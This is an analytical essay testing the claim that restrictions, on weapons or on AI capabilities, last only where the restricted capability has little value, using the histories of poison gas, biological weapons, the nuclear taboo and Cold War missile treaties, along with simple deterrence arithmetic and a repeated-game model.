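# Do restrictions on AI last only where nobody wants the capability?

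## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments and companies both restrict artificial intelligence (AI). Companies promise to stop developing a model once it reaches some level of danger, refuse certain customers, or keep a finished model to themselves. Governments control the export of advanced chips and outlaw particular uses. It is uncertain how long such restrictions will last, because the capabilities they cover keep becoming more useful. A capability here is anything a weapon or an AI system can do, such as choosing targets or finding flaws in software. Some historians and arms control scholars argue from the history of weapons that a restriction lasts only when those able to use the capability no longer want it. This claim can be called the obsolescence thesis.

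The usual example is that most armies gave up poison gas while the nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the difference to military value, because nuclear weapons do something for their owners that nothing else can. If the deciding factor were how much suffering a weapon causes, armies should have kept gas and given up nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, the claim would mean that today's restrictions will last only where the restricted capability has little value.

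### Three versions of the thesis

People hold different versions of the thesis. The strong version is that every lasting restriction is on something unwanted. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on the blog of the military historian Bret Devereaux, comes close to this: "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway". The essay then narrows the claim to the great powers, which must have lost interest in the weapon but may then enforce the ban against smaller states that still want it, so a ban that weak states resent is not a counterexample.

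The weak version of the claim is that low value makes a lasting restriction more likely. Lamberth and Scharre write that arms control "is most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable". Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed attempts to regulate weapons from poison to the atomic bomb and judged a weapon's effectiveness to be perhaps the most important of six factors. On his account, states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans fall on weapons of little effect, but call it "oversimplified" to conclude that useful weapons cannot be banned.

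In the dynamic version of the claim, a restriction may last for decades and still fail once the capability becomes more valuable. ACOUP predicts that gas warfare will return if someone develops an agent that defeats protective suits. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded unprecedented withdrawals in 2025 from the conventions on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. These withdrawals fit the dynamic version if the weapons had become more valuable to the states that left.

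One clear case of a powerful actor keeping to a limit on something it badly wanted would refute the strong version. It would not refute the weak version, which is a claim about proportions. Testing the dynamic version requires following a single restriction as the value of the capability changes, and noting whether the value or the restriction changed first.

A ban on something nobody wants can last for a century without being tested. A restriction *holds* if it stays in force, and actors obey it, after breaking it has become attractive. The strong version of the claim could be restated as saying that some restrictions last but none hold.

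### Who decides and who pays

CNAS sorts arms control agreements by the stage at which they act. Some block access to a technology, while others forbid production, cap numbers or regulate use in war. For the obsolescence thesis, the stage matters less than who decides to restrict the technology and who bears the burden of that decision.

| Kind of restriction | Who decides | Who bears the cost | Example |
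|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | The actor that has the capability or could build it | The same actor | A company keeps a model unreleased |
| Mutual restraint | Rivals together, each on condition that the others comply | Every party | US-Soviet missile treaties |
| Denial | A party that keeps the capability for itself | Mainly the party denied it, and sellers who lose a customer | Export controls on chips |
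| Legal prohibition | A government or legislature | People and firms under its law | A statute against one use of AI |

Cases of denial should be counted separately from cases of self-restraint. A state usually denies a technology to a rival because it prizes the technology, so export controls are not evidence of whether anyone will give up a capability of their own. A case of denial can still show whether an actor that wants something goes without it. Self-restraint is the cleaner test, although the label can mislead, because a state that gives up a weapon on its own may be responding to what its enemy does. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War without any agreement, but according to CNAS, it did so after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one.

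### What an actor weighs

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. The inequality below is an illustration made up for the purpose; none of the works named here states it in this form. An actor keeps to a limit as long as

*V* − *A* ≤ *pS* + *R* + *M*

Here *V* is what the capability is worth to the actor, *A* is what the best permitted alternative is worth, and the difference between them is the capability's value over the alternative. ACOUP makes the same comparison in considering whether a ton of gas does more than a ton of high explosive, rather than whether gas kills. On the right-hand side, *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* is the penalty, *R* is the loss the actor suffers when rivals respond by doing the same, and *M* is the damage to the actor's reputation and the burden on its conscience.

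A hypothetical company could sell an AI capability that its government has outlawed. The capability would bring in $100 million a year and the company's best lawful product brings in $70 million, so the value over the alternative is $30 million. The company estimates a one in five chance of being caught and fined $50 million, an expected penalty of $10 million a year. Rivals that now hold back would start selling too, which would cost it $15 million, and losing staff and offended customers would cost another $10 million. The right-hand side totals $35 million, so the company keeps to the limit by a margin of $5 million.

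If the rivals break the limit first, the company no longer has their restraint to lose, so *R* drops to zero and the right-hand side falls to 20. The company then breaks the limit too, although the capability is worth the same as before. If the rivals keep to the limit but demand grows until *V* reaches 120, the gap becomes 50, which is more than 35, and the company breaks the limit with every deterrent still in place. A better lawful product has the opposite effect: if *V* is 100 and *A* rises to 90, the gap shrinks to 10 and the expected fine alone covers it.

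The arithmetic is crude. Nobody retaliates against an unnoticed breach, so a more careful version would make *R* and most of *M* depend on *p* too. This is one reason arms control scholars give so much attention to verification, or checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement.

In these terms, the obsolescence thesis is that the right-hand side is usually near zero. If powerful actors escape punishment, if their rivals' choices don't depend on their own, and if shame matters little to them, then a limit survives only where *V* is no greater than *A*, meaning the capability is no better than its permitted substitute. The weak version can allow a somewhat larger right-hand side, as long as a wide gap usually exceeds it. In the dynamic version, the right-hand side also does not grow with the gap.

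Much of the scholarly dispute is therefore about which term can become large. Lamberth and Scharre think *R* can. They rely on the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the law of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a breach by one side almost always brought a breach by the other. To them, whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little compared with the fear of such retaliation. Morrow also concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare", as one would expect if *M* is generally small, because an actor restraining itself alone has little else on the right-hand side.

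Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, emphasize punishment, which may be a formal sanction or a rival's retaliation and so covers both *pS* and *R*. They argue that to deter a violation, punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of a two-period return to high tariffs is enough to support a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent return cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the more interesting result is that a rival that can do no worse than end the deal can enforce only a deal of limited ambition.

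Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue for *M*. They dispute what they call the "realist dictum that only useless weapons are banned". Part of their evidence is restraint in wars where the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, so *R* was close to zero.

### Circularity and selection

A test of the thesis can easily become circular. A defender can say that a weapon must have been valuable because its ban collapsed, or useless because its ban lasted. If the fate of the ban is the only evidence of the weapon's value, no history could count against the thesis.

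ACOUP mostly avoids this circularity. Its case that gas is a poor weapon rests on casualty figures and the low cost of gas masks, neither of which depends on whether a treaty survived. Its other evidence is less independent in places. ACOUP notes that the great powers have been destroying their stockpiles and spend little on new research into gas. But the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and forbids them to develop new ones, so the treaty could explain this behavior as well as indifference could. ACOUP answers that the same states will not make even token commitments on landmines or cluster munitions. That is a fair point about motives, but it is also circular because it infers a weapon's value from states' willingness to sign.

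Price and Tannenwald raise the harder problem that a restriction may itself lower the value of what it restricts. Military establishments rated gas favourably on many occasions. Historians often attribute its absence from the battlefields of the Second World War partly to armies being unprepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. In the terms of the inequality, a high *M* in one decade had produced a low *V* in the next. If they are right, an estimate of value made long after a ban tells us little about how much states gave up when they adopted it. The argument can be overused, since it could explain away any evidence that a weapon was useless. Estimating value from before the restriction addresses both problems.

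Selection can also mislead, because states choose which treaties to make. Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars who had found that states comply with most treaties, with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals are worth paying for. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, finds equally few in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to see broken, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little.

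Downs and colleagues judge treaties by "depth of cooperation" instead of counting violations. Depth is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, several celebrated agreements look shallow. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. States made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts. Downs and colleagues do find deeper agreements with little enforcement, including the START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. They are unsure how much weight to give START, because the baseline came from the plans of the Soviet Union, which was ceasing to exist.

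Counting the promises that AI companies keep has the same problem. A company that pledges never to build something it had no plan to build will have a perfect record. The count may also miss cases where a capability was in such demand that nobody proposed restricting it. As partial remedies, Downs and colleagues suggest using the trend before the agreement as a baseline and studying violations, which selection should distort less than it distorts the set of treaties.

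### Signs of value that do not depend on the outcome

Avoiding both traps requires measuring how much an actor wanted a capability separately from whether the restriction lasted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has tried to do this by collecting cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others, and recording how much value the actor gave up. The project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases. It estimates the value given up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and $1 billion to $10 billion a year for nuclear power in the countries that turned against it. For vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, it estimates $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic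 alone.

Much of this value would have gone to people who had no say in the decision. The ethics boards that approve medical trials do not receive the trillions that a faster vaccine saves, and AI Impacts attributes the missing trials partly to the boards' lopsided incentives. The *V* in the inequality is the value to whoever decides, which may be a small fraction of the value to the world. The list is also biased in the opposite direction from a list of treaties, because its compilers looked for restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which describes a "surprising array" of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, has the same limitation. Such collections can provide evidence against the strong version of the claim, but they don't show how common restraint is, and some of the technologies in them may have lost out because they worked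 badly.

The actors' behaviour is usually better evidence, and prices are the most direct kind. A buyer with a good substitute will not pay a large premium, so what customers offer for a restricted product, on the open market or to a smuggler, gives some indication of *V* − *A*, not just *V*. The revenue that sellers give up provides similar evidence, and a signed contract that a company gives up is stronger evidence than a market it says it might have entered. Lobbying gives a rough minimum, because a firm that spends ten million dollars to keep a practice legal presumably expects to gain more than that from the practice, though it may also be fighting over a precedent.

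Rivals' investment shows what actors outside the restriction think the capability is worth. ACOUP uses this evidence when it contrasts the neglect of poison gas with armed forces' spending on railguns and lasers. Investment can follow fashion or fear of what a competitor is doing, and armies have paid for plenty of weapons that turned out to be useless. This matters less for whether a restriction holds, because an actor decides whether to break it based on what it believes the capability is worth at the time, and spending is good evidence of that belief even if the belief is mistaken.

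## The case that only useless weapons get banned

The claim that states ban only useless weapons is about a century old. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) quotes an early version by the scholar M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 about the Hague peace conferences, where governments had tried to write rules for industrial war. The delegates condemned expanding bullets and dropping bombs from balloons, but left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone. Royse concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

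The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons supports this argument. It lasted five years. Governments renewed it in 1907, but Watts records that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all joined the first ban, did not ratify the new one. The airplane had been invented in between, and governments were far less willing to forbid bombing once they could do it well.

Today, people who argue that only useless weapons get banned rely mostly on the example of poison gas. If nations gave up gas only because it did not work, their opponents lose their best counterexample.

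### Why a modern army has little use for gas

In ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, Bret Devereaux starts his argument with how armies fight. By the end of the First World War, artillery and machine guns could destroy almost anything that stood still or advanced in a dense line. The armies that coped best learned to spread out, hide, and move quickly around an enemy's strong points. Devereaux calls this the modern system, a term he takes from Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power*. It requires expensive vehicles and radios, long training, and a government that trusts junior officers to make their own decisions, which many dictators do not. In 1991 Iraq had the tanks but not the training, and more than 25,000 of its soldiers were killed, compared with 292 from the coalition.

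An army that wins by keeping up its speed gains little from gas. Mustard gas can stay on the ground for days, so an army that uses it to break a line must then cross the contaminated ground or wait for it to clear. Sarin, a nerve agent, clears quickly, but it is expensive, degrades in storage and does little harm to crews in sealed vehicles.

Devereaux estimates that protecting a soldier from gas costs $500 to $600, including about $270 for a good mask and somewhat less for a suit. The soldier's rifle costs about $700. A rich army can easily afford the protective gear, which removes most of the value of thousands of tons of enemy chemical weapons, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb.

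He also cites the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which five members of a doomsday cult released about five liters of sarin, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. Devereaux reasons that if sarin killed so few people in a packed, enclosed space, an army would need tons of it in the open. This is the weakest step in his argument, because amateurs are a poor guide to what an army could do with purpose-built bombs. An army would need tons of sarin, but not very many. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, on whom Devereaux relies elsewhere, estimates in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (1990) that about one ton would cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across an open square kilometer. Seven 500-pound bombs could deliver that much, although the weather can change the amount needed by a factor of ten or more.

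The argument also accounts for the armies that still use gas. Iraq turned to gas in its 1980 to 1988 war with Iran after its attempt at a war of movement had failed. Iranian forces sometimes lacked rifles, let alone gas masks. In the Syrian civil war, Bashar al-Assad's forces used gas in long sieges, mostly against civilians. ACOUP compares gas with what each army would have used instead, which for Assad was often a barrel packed with explosives, nails and scrap. A modern army has guided bombs and better infantry. American, British and Iraqi forces took Fallujah in less than two months, while the fighting in Aleppo went on for four years. Strong armies therefore have little use for gas, because they can beat weak armies without it and it does not work well against other strong ones.

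### Gas and high explosive

In Meselson's comparison, gas is a poor weapon only against an enemy who has prepared for it. Against soldiers without protection, he finds, gas could often match or beat the same weight of high explosive, and could do much better against men in foxholes. But a full outfit of mask and suit gives essentially complete protection against every known agent. He counts about 200 wars between 1918 and 1990. Only a few involved gas, and in each of those the side under attack had no masks at first. On this account, gas will stay a poor weapon only as long as armies keep buying masks.

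The evidence from the First World War is less one-sided than Devereaux suggests. He thinks the casualty figures very clearly show that a ton of high explosive was more effective than a ton of mustard gas. Meselson compares German ammunition records with British casualties for 1917 and 1918 and finds that gas shells and explosive shells were about equally effective. Gas looks even more effective in the American figures. *Chemical Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes about a quarter of the estimated 272,000 American injuries to gas. Meselson distrusts the American figures because a 1926 Army study attributed most of the recorded gas cases to malingering.

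His better argument is that gas casualties achieved little militarily. Gas mainly hurt men who were staying in one place. When troops left their trenches to attack, machine guns and artillery stopped them. For more than a year only Germany had mustard gas, the most effective agent of the war, and this had no evident effect on the course of the fighting.

The order of events also favors the thesis. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone knew whether they would work. Once the First World War had settled into trenches, commanders hoped that gas would break the stalemate cheaply. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* quotes the developer of a British device who promised to bring the cost of killing Germans down to "sixteen shillings apiece". Both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the declaration. After gas had fallen short of these hopes, governments banned it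 again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and this time the armies in Europe kept to the ban through the Second World War. This fits the dynamic version, which predicts that a ban fails while a weapon looks decisive and lasts once it does not. But gas had also killed an estimated 90,000 people by 1918, so the war left governments horrified by gas as well as disappointed in it, and we cannot tell from the order of events alone which of these mattered.

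CNAS doubts that gas is such a poor weapon, even now. Merely threatening to use it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. CNAS argues that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted. Meselson had already noted that in cool or temperate weather, trained units in field exercises lost little by wearing full protection. In hot weather, the American protective outfit has about the same effect as raising the temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit, and hard physical work becomes dangerous. Watts cites an experiment in which soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in the suits in the heat. Gas therefore has some real use in hot climates, even against a well-equipped enemy. Anyone defending the thesis has to show that the trouble gas causes the attacker outweighs this benefit.

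### What else makes a ban likely

Lamberth and Scharre hold that states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. Bullets that leave glass in the body are a simple case, since X-rays cannot find the glass and it gives the army no advantage. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is similar, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. In both examples, a ban gives up little military value, so the weapon's horribleness decides the outcome.

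Nobody has an independent measure of how horrible a weapon is, so one can always say after a ban that the weapon must have been horrible enough. CNAS admits that judgments about horribleness are not always logical. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas on enemy soldiers, even though police may use it on rioters.

Watts and Crootof each reviewed the history of attempted weapons bans and listed what the successful ones had in common. Besides effectiveness, Watts considers whether a weapon is new, whether armies have widely adopted it, whether field hospitals can treat its wounds, whether it upsets the balance of power, and whether the public has turned against it. He divides effectiveness into the power to win outright and the power to reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Incendiary weapons have survived intense campaigns against them largely because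 they can reach men inside fortifications.

Crootof lists eight factors that affect whether a weapons ban succeeds. Some concern the weapon itself, namely whether it causes needless suffering, can distinguish soldiers from civilians, works, and could be replaced by something else that does the same job. The rest are political, such as clear wording, earlier rules, public campaigns and the commitment of the states that matter. She finds that most failed bans tried to forbid a weapon that was both extremely effective and, at the time, the only means to some end. This is close to the "value over the alternative" term in the inequality. But she rejects the conclusion that effective weapons can never be banned. Her leading counterexample is gas, which she thinks has proved useful in many situations.

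Devereaux and Crootof use the same ban as evidence for opposite conclusions. They disagree partly over which countries' use counts. Iraq found gas useful in the 1980s and the United States did not, and Devereaux's thesis is only about great powers. The lists of factors can't settle the question, because Watts and Crootof drew them from the same small set of bans that the factors are supposed to explain.

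### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason, arguing in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020) explains Gray's reasoning in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. States want to limit their enemies' weapons, but the hostility that makes a limit desirable also keeps them from agreeing to one. If relations become friendly, agreement is easy but no longer matters much.

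Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies this to the present. He argues that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France and cannot get a worthwhile one with Russia or China, because those two see their military buildups as the way to displace American power. He notes that the Soviet Union's greatest buildup of weapons for striking American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which American officials had expected to make such a buildup unnecessary.

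Gray thinks the obstacle to arms control is the relationship between the states, whereas Devereaux thinks it is the value of the weapon. The two views lead to different predictions when bitter enemies both have reason to fear a weapon. Britain and Germany were in that position over gas in 1940, and neither used it against the other. Gray's defenders could answer that this was deterrence rather than arms control, or that neither side wanted gas anyway. Such answers make the paradox hard to test, because whenever enemies keep an agreement, someone can say that they must not have needed it.

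### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Crootof notes that the US government had concluded that the weapons had limited military effectiveness. Germs act slowly and may infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. It also had reason to want other countries to give up biological weapons, since they were cheap and easy to make and might help weaker states most. An international convention banning them followed in 1972. So far, this is what the thesis would predict.

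The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The ban lasted, but the Soviet Union broke it while the United States complied. This partly supports the thesis, because only the Soviet Union, of the two superpowers, wanted the weapons. But a violation on this scale also suggests that the weapons were not useless. Watts lists features that might attract an attacker, including tiny doses, surprise and the extreme difficulty of defense. American officials had found the weapons of little use to the United States, which had better alternatives. The thesis therefore has to be about what each government believes a weapon is worth to it, and in 1972 the Soviet government apparently still believed that this one was worth a great deal.

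The case also doesn't show that wanting the weapons was enough to break the ban. The convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught. As long as its program stayed secret, it also wouldn't provoke the Americans into restarting theirs. With so little to deter cheating, even a government that wanted the weapons only moderately might have done the same.

### Did the stigma make gas useless?

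If Price and Tannenwald are right that opposition to gas kept armies from making it a standard weapon, their argument would reverse Devereaux's explanation. The political scientist Richard Price accepted in 2013 that gas never lived up to the fears of the 1920s, when people expected aircraft to poison whole cities, but he attributed this partly to the taboo. New weapons usually have serious flaws, and armies improve them until they find a use for them. The American Legion (2013) describes gas as an exception because this process stopped early. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price 1995) offers some direct evidence from Germany, citing a postwar history that attributes the low priority of chemical weapons there partly to legal restraints.

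Later weapons research is hard to reconcile with Price's account. Meselson reports that chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and found nothing better than the nerve and blister agents already in stock. The newest American shells in 1990 released an agent almost 50 years old. According to ACOUP, both superpowers also spent the Cold War looking for a way to use gas in battle against each other, and gave up. Stigma did not stop the search, though it may have mattered more in the 1930s, when armies were deciding what to train for and their opponents were less well protected.

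Price is more persuasive on how a ban gains strength over time. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used it. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* adds that nobody present knew why he had not. Something similar has happened with germ weapons. Crootof observes that military manuals now tend to describe them as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, not because a treaty forbids them. If officers come to think this way, a ban can outlast the calculation that first produced it, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis.

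### The Second World War

Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe between 1939 and 1945, although both had large stocks. Meselson attributes this mainly to soldiers' low opinion of gas. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked his planners whether gas would help against the German flying bombs then hitting England, and they replied that it was unlikely to do more than high explosive. After the war Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators that the army had not thought gas useful compared with other munitions. The planners' reply is the better evidence because they gave it during the war to a leader who was considering gas, although he had asked them a rather narrow question.

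Other historians emphasize the fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the subject, reports that the Allies always intended to use gas if the enemy did. Devereaux doubts that this was the main reason. He argues that every side had already escalated as far as it could by 1941, and that Stalin would hardly have held back a winning weapon when the Germans were close to Moscow. But even a leader without scruples could fear having his own cities gassed. Churchill and Roosevelt both threatened massive attacks on or near population centers if the other side used gas first, and Meselson accepts that such threats played some part.

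Armies did use gas in the 1930s and early 1940s, Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China, and these cases fit nearly every theory. The victims at first had no masks, which fits Meselson and Devereaux's explanation. They also had little means of responding with gas of their own, which fits explanations that stress retaliation. Price offers another reading, that governments quietly tolerated gas outside what they called the civilized world.

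The American war against Japan is more informative. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* points out that the United States did not use gas there even as other restraints were weakening. President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died, and racist propaganda had made its use more acceptable to the public. Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves and bunkers on hot islands, and Meselson's evidence is that gas works best against dug-in troops and that protective clothing is hardest to wear in the heat. Devereaux's theory does not explain this restraint well. Its best explanation is that the Americans were winning with the weapons they already had.

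Price has the opposite difficulty with 1915, when armies soon used gas despite a treaty and an ancient revulsion against poison. He can say that the norm was still young, but then he needs another explanation for why it survived its worst violation, and an obvious candidate is that armies found gas disappointing.

### Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013 a sarin attack in Syria killed about 1,400 people. Price argues that the violation strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides denied responsibility, and under international pressure Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to destroy its stocks. No outside government had taken meaningful action in response to about 100,000 deaths from other weapons. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s had also met a much weaker response.

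Devereaux explains well why Assad wanted gas, but not why foreign governments cared so much about a weapon they considered ineffective. He does accept that reputation can matter. He supposes that Assad was already so isolated that he had little more to lose, and that a ruler who depended more on foreign support might have decided differently. This concession is significant because most governments depend on foreign support.

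In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Russia denied it. Devereaux would expect gas to come back in trench fighting, but he would expect weak armies to use it, and Russia is one of the powers supposed to have lost interest. The choice of agents fits either theory. An army may use tear gas to make its ordinary weapons more effective against men without masks, as Meselson says happened in the Vietnam War. Russia may have avoided nerve agents because they would add little to this, or because it expected the world to react as it had to sarin in Syria.

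## The case that wanted weapons can be limited

Ineffectiveness can't explain the restraint governments have shown with nuclear weapons. The world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, yet no government has used one in war since August 1945. Some scholars credit a moral stigma strong enough to stop governments from using a weapon that would have helped them. Others point to Cold War treaties in which rivals limited missiles that both wanted. If either group is right, the strong version of the obsolescence thesis is wrong.

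### The nuclear taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the usual explanation, fear of a nuclear reply, does not fully explain why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them against enemies without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq in 1991. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them, as China did in Korea and Argentina did in the Falklands. Tannenwald suggests that these attackers may have counted on a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, which she calls a taboo.

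Tannenwald's evidence includes a change in how American leaders talked. During the Korean War, and again in a 1954 crisis over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, some top officials discussed using nuclear weapons openly and apparently seriously. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 there was little serious discussion of it, although the American arsenal had grown enormously. But the Soviet ability to strike back had also grown, so the timing fits deterrence as well as it fits a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation. She thinks luck also played a part and the prohibition is not yet fully robust.

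Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, reply that such norms merely reflect what powerful states want anyway. They can also argue that deterrence explains restraint in the small wars. An atomic bomb on Vietnam might have drawn in China or the Soviet Union, or persuaded other countries to build their own bombs. In the inequality, the restraint would then come from *R*, the response of rivals, not *M*, reputation and conscience.

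Another difficulty is that nuclear weapons may have added little. Tannenwald argues that a small one would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians. But the coalition won that war easily without one, so it had little to gain. Vietnam supports her argument better, because the United States lost there despite dropping conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. However, guerrillas in a forest offer few targets for an atomic bomb.

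The taboo also applies only to firing the weapons. Most of their value lies in frightening other governments, and the nuclear powers kept that value. Tannenwald's history is therefore good evidence that stigma can restrain a use of moderate value, but it does not show that states will give up a capability they prize. Sweden and Switzerland come closer to showing that. Both once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, but they never built them, even though they had no American promise of protection.

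### What the missile treaties limited

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson sent a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, credits it with starting the process that led to the first treaties on strategic weapons. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build defenses against Soviet missiles, and to build more missiles that could get through Soviet defenses. If he gave in, he argued, Kosygin would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

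The letter shows that the obsolescence thesis is ambiguous. A weapon can be worth a great deal to a country whose rival lacks it and almost nothing once both have it. Each government then wants the weapon, even though both would be better off if neither had it. This kind of reasoning led to three agreements.

| Agreement | What it limited | What both sides kept | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
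| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses: two sites each with 100 interceptors per site, reduced to one site in 1974 | One defended site, research, and all their offensive missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | The number of launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Their existing missiles, their bombers, and the right to put more warheads on each missile | Satellites and other intelligence |
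| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Long-range missiles, missiles on ships and aircraft, and the nuclear warheads from the destroyed missiles | Inspections on each other's territory for 13 years |

SALT I mostly redirected the arms competition. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to fit several warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed. Perkovich describes how American presidents won support for arms control by promising the armed forces other weapons. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several motives at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty saw it as offering disarmament,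 stability and advantage over the other side.

A defender of the thesis can fairly argue that missile defense was a poor weapon in 1972. Attackers could add warheads more cheaply than defenders could add interceptors, and the United States shut down its one permitted site within months of finishing it. As the dynamic version of the thesis predicts, the United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran, even though Russia was complying.

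The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the missiles were modern and they worked. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Critics attribute the treaty to politics. In a 2021 brief for the think tank CSBA, the former American official Eric Edelman argues that agreement became possible because changes inside the Soviet Union had largely settled the quarrel over who would control Europe, which is Gray's paradox again. Perkovich answers that the influence runs both ways, since working on arms restraint can itself improve relations between enemies.

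The treaty ended after other countries had acquired the missiles it banned. In 2007 Russia's defense minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted such missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia and the United States tried to make the ban global, but no other country would sign. According to CSBA, Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop missiles with the prohibited ranges, and the United States withdrew in 2019. By then China was building a force that reached more than 1,250 land-based missiles in those ranges. The value of the missiles rose before the restriction failed, as the dynamic version predicts. But the treaty bound only Russia and the United States, and neither could use it to restrain China.

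### When restraint pays

A simple repeated game shows when rivals can keep a limit on something they both want. In each round, two governments choose between restraint and cheating. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, they are in an open race and each gets 1. When the game is played only once, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat.

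When the game is repeated, each government can promise to hold back until it sees the other cheat, and threaten to race forever after that. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on how much the governments care about the future, which the discount factor, δ, measures. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today.

Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

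3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. So δ must be at least 0.5.

If the other side takes two rounds to notice, the cheater collects 5 twice before the race begins. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ², so δ must be at least about 0.71. If the other side notices at once but the cheater collects 9, the condition is 3 ≥ 9 − 8δ, and δ must be at least 0.75. In this example, one extra round of secrecy raises the required δ almost as much as an 80 percent larger reward for cheating.

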